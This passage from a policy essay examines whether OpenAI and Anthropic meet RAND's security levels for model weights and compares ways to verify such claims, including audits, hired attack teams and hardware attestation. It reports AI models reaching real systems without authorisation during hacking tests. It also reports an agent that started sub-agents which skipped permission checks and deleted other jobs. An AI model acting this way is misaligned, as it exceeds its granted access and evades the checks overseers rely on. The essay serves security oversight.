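The blogger also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but didn't. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it can't make everything public because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

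### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, said it could not verify the report and that neither company had immediately responded to its questions. Reuters also called RAND's levels "a widely accepted set of standards", though RAND has not claimed that they are widely accepted.

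The fullest retelling of the newspaper's report is *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), published by a small technology news site. According to this article, Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Brianna Rosen, who has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves and used to work on the National Security Council, was harsher than the two unnamed sources, telling the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

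The rating changed as other outlets repeated it. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts the companies at or below SL3, but the summary above the article places them below the "required" level. No law requires SL3. On 6 December, the Israeli outlet ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) described the assessments as carried out at the two companies. That suggests inspectors were on site, which contradicts Anthropic's objection.

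"Just below SL3" is also hard to interpret, because RAND defines no levels between SL2 and SL3. Strictly speaking, a company that lacks one SL3 measure and has no comparable substitute has completed only SL2, the same as a company that lacks twenty. Without knowing which measures are missing, an outsider can't tell whether a company needs a few weeks or several years to reach SL3.

Anthropic's objection is a good reason to doubt that RAND could have confirmed SL3, because without access RAND could not measure how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, read the logs or attempt a break-in. But an assessor needs much less information to find a shortfall. Anthropic publicly excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it promises to defend against. That is enough to conclude that the company hasn't shown it meets all of SL3, although its actual defences may be stronger than it promises.

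Anthropic has also judged its competitors' security, presumably without access to their internal systems. It wrote in August that no frontier developer could stop the strongest attackers. The claim is still plausible, because nobody has shown how to stop them.

For OpenAI, the rating depends more on the two unnamed sources and on Rosen. Rosen, the two sources and *Closing the AI Security Gap* all put the leading companies close to SL3. Their agreement would be strong evidence if the three assessments were independent, but they may be based on the same documents and on conversations with the same people.

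None of the accounts suggests that either company can reliably stop a leading state, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it can. According to Mehta, Rosen thinks better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and should have to.

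### What incidents reveal about a level

In the best-known recent incident, in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. According to the blog post on the August report, they obtained a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which was far more capable than Anthropic's previous best model. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not obtain any weights or customer data.

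This incident is weak evidence about Anthropic's security level, because permission to use a model is separate from permission to read its weights. But it shows that a supplier can create a security weakness, as RAND warned when it set rules for suppliers at SL3. It also shows that a fast response helps less when the company takes two weeks to notice. Even at one megabit per second, a thief with two weeks inside the systems that hold the weights could copy more than a tenth of a one-terabyte model.

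An attacker can also benefit from access to a model without stealing its weights. In its analysis, Anthropic treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a distillation attack if training on them makes the copier's model measurably better at dangerous tasks. A program sending one request every two minutes would collect that many in two weeks.

In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. RAND's levels for model weights don't measure protection against the theft of such information, and the break-in is too old to reveal much about OpenAI's defences in 2026.

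Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes a more recent break-in at OpenAI by participants in a bug-hunting programme. The weakness they exploited is evidence against the company's defences, but they found it through the kind of outside testing that RAND recommends. A company that never invited such testing would have avoided the bad publicity but would still have the flaw.

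Some incidents are more relevant to whether a company would notice a theft. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during tests of their hacking skills. Another company had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". According to thezvi, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The incidents involved test environments, not the systems that guard the weights, but SL4 and SL5 also depend on effective isolation and on detecting when it fails.

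Another case happened inside Anthropic, on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task, and Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such computers.

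An agent that works with an employee's permissions has much the same access as an insider. A human thief with those permissions would have tried not to break anything, so Anthropic might not have noticed. This suggests that the monitoring on Anthropic's list of controls had gaps where it was needed most, though the data limit and the two-person rule might still have stopped the thief from copying the weights.

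A failure in Anthropic's misuse safeguards is a reason for caution about such lists in general. From May 2025, when the company announced ASL-3, until April 2026, its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from outside contractors who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people were involved. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so Anthropic had no alarm to investigate and could have sincerely told an assessor during those eleven months that the filters were in place. It later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

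Most of these cases come from Anthropic, largely because it published them. The blogger thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would disclose them all. A company that publishes nothing may have had more or fewer incidents, so the number of known incidents is a poor way to rank developers.

A record without known thefts is also weak evidence of security. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company at SL3 has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, a weaker company has a 40% chance, and half of all thefts become known. An outsider who starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to be either should raise the chance that it is at SL3 to only 54% after a year without a known theft. A known theft should lower it to 20%. A year without a known theft would be even weaker evidence if the thieves were very good at hiding, and leading states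 are probably the best at it.

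## How a claimed level could be verified

Outsiders can't settle the dispute over whether OpenAI and Anthropic have reached SL3, because they can't see the companies' defences. An assessor with full access would know much more, but a security level would still be harder to check than most things companies certify.

### Why a level is hard to check

Any serious check of a claimed level depends on information that the developer can't safely publish, such as its network plans, alarm settings and unfixed security flaws. Publishing these details would save anyone trying to steal the model weights months of work.

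The absence of known thefts proves little, and nobody can hire the attackers who define the top levels, because they work for foreign states.

A level also applies to the whole organisation, while an assessor usually sees a sample. Suppose a developer keeps copies of its weights on 200 servers and has failed to secure one of them. A thief could steal the weights from that one server, but an assessor who inspects 20 servers at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

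A developer's systems and staff also keep changing, so a certificate that was correct in January could be wrong by March. As an invented example, suppose a developer makes 50 changes a week and each has a one in a thousand chance of opening a serious gap. The chance of at least one gap within a year is then 1 − 0.999^2600, or about 93%, though a good security team would close many gaps quickly.

Five methods could help. The last column of the table is a judgement, since nobody has tested these methods against RAND's levels.

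| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Levels it could support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring published documents | Safety frameworks and other public reports | A score for the company's promises | None, though it can reveal a promise that falls short of a level |
| Audit against a list of controls | Records, settings, site visits and interviews | A list of controls in place and missing | SL1 to SL3, and parts of SL4 |
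| Hired attack team | Permission to attack, often with the system's design and an employee's login | The routes that worked and those that failed | SL1 and SL2, and to some extent SL3 |
| Hardware that proves what software is running | Signed reports from chips and a list of approved programs | Proof about particular machines | Single controls at SL4 and SL5 |
| Review by cleared government staff | All of the above, plus secret intelligence | An approval or refusal, perhaps with secret reasons | SL4, and an informed opinion on SL5 |

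### Scoring what companies publish

Document scoring is the easiest method, because it needs no cooperation from the company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They rated each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

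A company's security scores could differ widely between criteria. Meta scored 75% for stating how well it would protect models at each level of danger, but only 10% for describing the measures. OpenAI scored 10% and 40% on the same two criteria. Amazon scored highest for describing its measures, at 74%, with nearly three pages of details such as the encryption standards it uses. xAI and Naver scored zero.

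G42 got the top score for security goals, 90%, partly because it wrote that even state-sponsored thieves should be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. A company can write that without putting any security measures in place. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

Google DeepMind scored 50% for quantitative security goals, largely because it pairs RAND's levels with capability thresholds. That score seems generous, since RAND never quantified how often a system at each level should stop an attack.

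Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive way for third parties to confirm that their security measures were sufficient, and each scored 25%. Anthropic also promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. The scores cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was replaced in 2026.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Without independent audits, outsiders can't judge how careful a company is by how much it has written down.

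The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more kinds of evidence but covers security less. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five companies answered. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

None of the 37 indicators is specifically about protecting weights, so security can affect a company's grade only through broader indicators, such as how the company treats the risks it has identified. A company could therefore raise its overall grade by improving its whistleblowing policy while its weights became easier to steal. The Future of Life Institute also criticises some of the frameworks for lacking independent audits, which document scoring cannot replace.

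### Audits, and contractors who graded themselves

An auditor can check whether employees log in with security keys or whether two people approved each copy of the weights. Measures that lack an explicit standard are harder to verify. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, compared RAND's 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of rules and guidance, including NIST's catalogue and the payment card standard. It found no explicit standard for several measures, such as the four independent layers of defence at SL4, the vetting of investors, and the monitoring of how people use the weights. An auditor could confirm that a developer vets its investors but would have to judge without a standard whether the vetting was good enough.

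Who checks the claim also matters. The US Defense Department requires contractors that hold sensitive information to follow cybersecurity rules, and at first it let them attest to their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the rules. Some lacked multifactor authentication, and some did a poor job of managing known flaws or protecting sensitive files. The department now requires many contractors to get an independent assessment to win contracts.

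This precedent is close to the AI case because RAND's SL3 benchmark draws on NIST's requirements for such contractors. Some of these contractors had vouched for their own security while lacking multifactor authentication, which RAND expects even at SL1.

US health regulators had a similar experience. In the early years of the rules on patient data, they relied mainly on self-assessments, then audited a sample of organisations and found widespread violations. They also had too few investigators. The number fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60 for more than a million organisations. AI regulators would have an easier task, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

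Independent certification avoids the bias of a company assessing itself, but it can still fail if the assessor's tools are unreliable. The payment card industry uses automated scans to check companies' networks for weaknesses. When researchers tested the scanning tools, some did not consistently detect known flaws, and Mitch and colleagues report that companies with serious unrepaired weaknesses had sometimes received certificates.

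### What a failed attack can prove

Hired attackers test whether the controls work together, which an auditor with a checklist may miss. Their successes are more informative than their failures. If a developer stopped 90% of the attacks in some class, two small teams would both get in on their first attempt only 1% of the time, so if both did, that would be strong evidence against the developer's claim.

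Supporting a claimed level would take many failed attacks. To be 95% confident that a developer stops at least 90% of a class of attacks, an assessor would need to see 29 independent attempts all fail, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. At the upper limits of RAND's attack budgets, 29 attempts would cost up to $29 million for SL3, $290 million for SL4 and $29 billion for SL5. The developer would also have to keep its defences unchanged throughout, but no sensible company would do so after learning of a weakness.

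Government teams can simulate a state attack more realistically than commercial ones. In one exercise, a team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, spent eight months testing a federal agency's defences, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months. Some government teams also use secret intelligence about how countries such as China and Russia operate. Mitch and colleagues recommend offering such tests to AI developers. However, even eight months is shorter than the year RAND allows for an OC4 operation, and a team that must obey the law can't use tactics such as threatening an employee's family.

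### Hardware that proves what software is running

Some modern processors can prove to a remote computer which software they are running. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The assessor's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If anyone has changed even one character of the software, the fingerprint no longer matches.

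This method suits companies that want to keep their defences secret, because the assessor can receive the fingerprint without the software. It also works continuously, so the assessor doesn't have to wait a year to learn of a change. Someone still has to examine the approved program for flaws beforehand, because a matching fingerprint proves only that the program is the expected one.

The method covers only the machines that take part, so an old server holding a forgotten copy of the weights would send no report. A signed report also doesn't show whether guards patrol the building or an employee is taking bribes. The method could support a claim to meet the SL4 rule that only audited code may handle the weights, but not a claim to SL4 as a whole.

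In 2025, Mitch and colleagues wrote that the newest AI chips supported confidential computing, the technology behind such proofs, but nobody had used it at the scale of frontier training. They expected the largest data centres to contain millions of chips within a few years. If 0.01% of a million chips failed to report at any given moment, the operator would have 100 gaps to explain. The study recommends government funding for large trials.

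### Reviewers with security clearance

Cleared government reviewers may know what foreign intelligence services can do, an advantage no other reviewers have. This matters most for SL4 and SL5, because whether a developer meets those levels depends on what those services can do. The US government already supervises companies that handle classified information, and it can withdraw their permission to handle it.

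A secret review is hard to trust because foreign governments, customers and rival developers can't check the verdict, and a government that relies on a developer's models might be reluctant to fail that developer. The reviewers' files would also attract spies because they would detail every leading developer's weaknesses, and the suspected break-ins at the CIA and FBI suggest that a government network might not keep spies out.

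### Four ways to organise the checks

Somebody also has to choose the assessors, see their findings and act on them. Mitch and colleagues studied how other American industries do this, looking at the rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, defence contractors' sensitive data, cloud services for federal agencies, health care and payment cards. They concluded that such a scheme needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance, and that weakness in any of these tends to leave gaps in security.

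The rules for chemical plants come closest to RAND's security goals. They set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft, and let each plant decide how to achieve them. The plant submits a security plan, and inspectors judge whether it is good enough. This approach suits sites as different as a factory and a university laboratory, but the inspectors' judgement is partly subjective. Reviewers also found that the government had not revised its cybersecurity guidance for the plants in more than a decade. The government's legal authority over the plants lapsed in 2023.

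From these cases, the study developed four models for AI:

| Model | Who checks | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory government standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department, with government attack teams | Covers every high-risk developer, can set the highest bar and can punish failure | Heaviest burden; the regulator may lack expertise and companies may do only the minimum |
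| Authorisation for federal use | Accredited outside assessors, with a federal office making the decision | Builds on existing purchasing rules, so it could start sooner | Covers only developers that want federal business, and strict rules might drive them away |
| Industry certification | Accredited outside auditors, with an industry committee making the decision | Uses developers' expertise and may win their support | Little reason to join, and commercial interests may lower the bar |
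| Self-regulation with government help | The companies, with optional government tests | No compulsory burden | Uneven security, with improvements only in some areas |

The mandatory model would sort developers by the computing power they use for training. Those above 10^26 operations would face regular audits and government attack tests, and would have to meet goals in line with SL3 and SL4. They would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines for critical failures would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day of delay, and the regulator could halt training. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to which models are worth stealing. A company can distil a large model into a smaller one that takes much less computing power to train, and the smaller model might fall into a lower tier even if it is nearly as dangerous.

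US agencies can use AI models through approved cloud services, but developers don't have to apply the same protections to the systems on which they built the models. The federal authorisation model would close this gap by requiring developers to meet the equivalent of SL4 for models that handle law enforcement data, for example, and SL5 for those that handle secret and top-secret data. Taken literally, the SL5 requirement would exclude every developer, since RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024. Anthropic already supplies models for secret and top-secret work, so the government would have to grant exceptions or lower the requirement.

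An industry scheme would publish a register of certified models and could expel companies that broke its rules. The electricity industry ran a voluntary scheme of this kind for years, but some companies did not fully comply. The industry body asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005. AI developers compete more directly than most electricity companies, so they probably have even less reason to expose one another's failings.

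The fourth model would do little to solve the verification problem. A developer could ask a government team to test its defences, but it would not have to, and it could keep the result private.

Mitch and colleagues expect the mandatory model to achieve the most security and self-regulation to achieve the least. That is plausible, but nobody has tried these designs. They interviewed 17 people, relatively few of whom worked at AI companies at the time, and found too little public data to tell which existing schemes had made companies most secure. Their clearest finding, that companies comply less without independent checks, is based on audits of real organisations.

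### METR's access to Anthropic

The best recent example of deep access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addresses how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, not its security. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for just over eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing, test results and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

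METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

The agreement gave METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers therefore know roughly where they are relying on METR's judgement.

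How much an assessor has to withhold depends on the subject. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The information redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was not important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. A security assessment would probably be more like the November case, because the most informative evidence would often be an unfixed flaw.

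The same kind of agreement could work for SL2 or SL3, but the team would need different skills and more time. RAND's list for SL3 calls for an in-house security team of at least 24 people, and two or three outsiders could not check all their work in eleven weeks. Readers would also find the result harder to judge. METR could publish that its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, which gives outsiders some idea of how much the result depends on the method, but nobody publishes comparable figures on how well companies protect their weights.

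Deep access also creates a risk, because an assessor who can see what an employee sees is an insider in RAND's sense, and a thief may find the assessor easier to attack than the developer. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models in March and run up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

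Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven such risks, including theft of the model, stolen logins and access that outlasts the assessment. Their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. They found that developers restrict access because of these risks, which leaves assessors without the information they need. They recommend giving each assessor only the access the task requires, for a limited time. Access is easier to limit in this way for a model test than for a security assessment, because a security assessor also has to look for systems the developer forgot to list.

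### Whether a verdict is enough

Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, because publishing them would help thieves or rivals. Anthropic's answer is to let outside evaluators see such information and publish their reasoned conclusions. It wants these evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

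The case for secrecy is stronger for some details than for others. At SL3, RAND expects attackers hired to test security to receive the system's design and source code, so a developer at that level shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Publishing an unrepaired flaw, however, would help thieves immediately. Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment, and readers can't tell from a redaction alone whether it serves security or the company's reputation.

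A trusted assessor could avoid most of these problems by publishing only the verdict, like the short attestation in the payment card scheme. Readers would learn too little from "SL3" alone, so the assessor could add details that wouldn't help a thief much: the date, the systems and sites covered, the methods used, the attacker assumed, and whether the developer had withheld anything important.

Ajeya Cotra objects to relying on assessors in this way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that a field can't develop safety standards if it has to depend on opaque judgement. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, for which there are no settled methods of measurement and companies rarely make claims that anyone can cleanly verify. At the lower security levels, by contrast, experts largely agree on the measures and an auditor can check many of them.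 Her objection is stronger for SL4 and SL5. RAND's own experts disagreed about what would stop a state, so a secret verdict would hide reasoning that other experts would want to challenge.

A regulator could at least test the assessors without revealing any developer's secrets. It could have two teams assess the same company separately, then publish whether they reached the same level. At the regulator's request, the developer could also plant ten harmless weaknesses, and the regulator could publish how many each team found. Researchers exposed the poor payment card scanners in a similar way, by checking whether the scanners could find known flaws.
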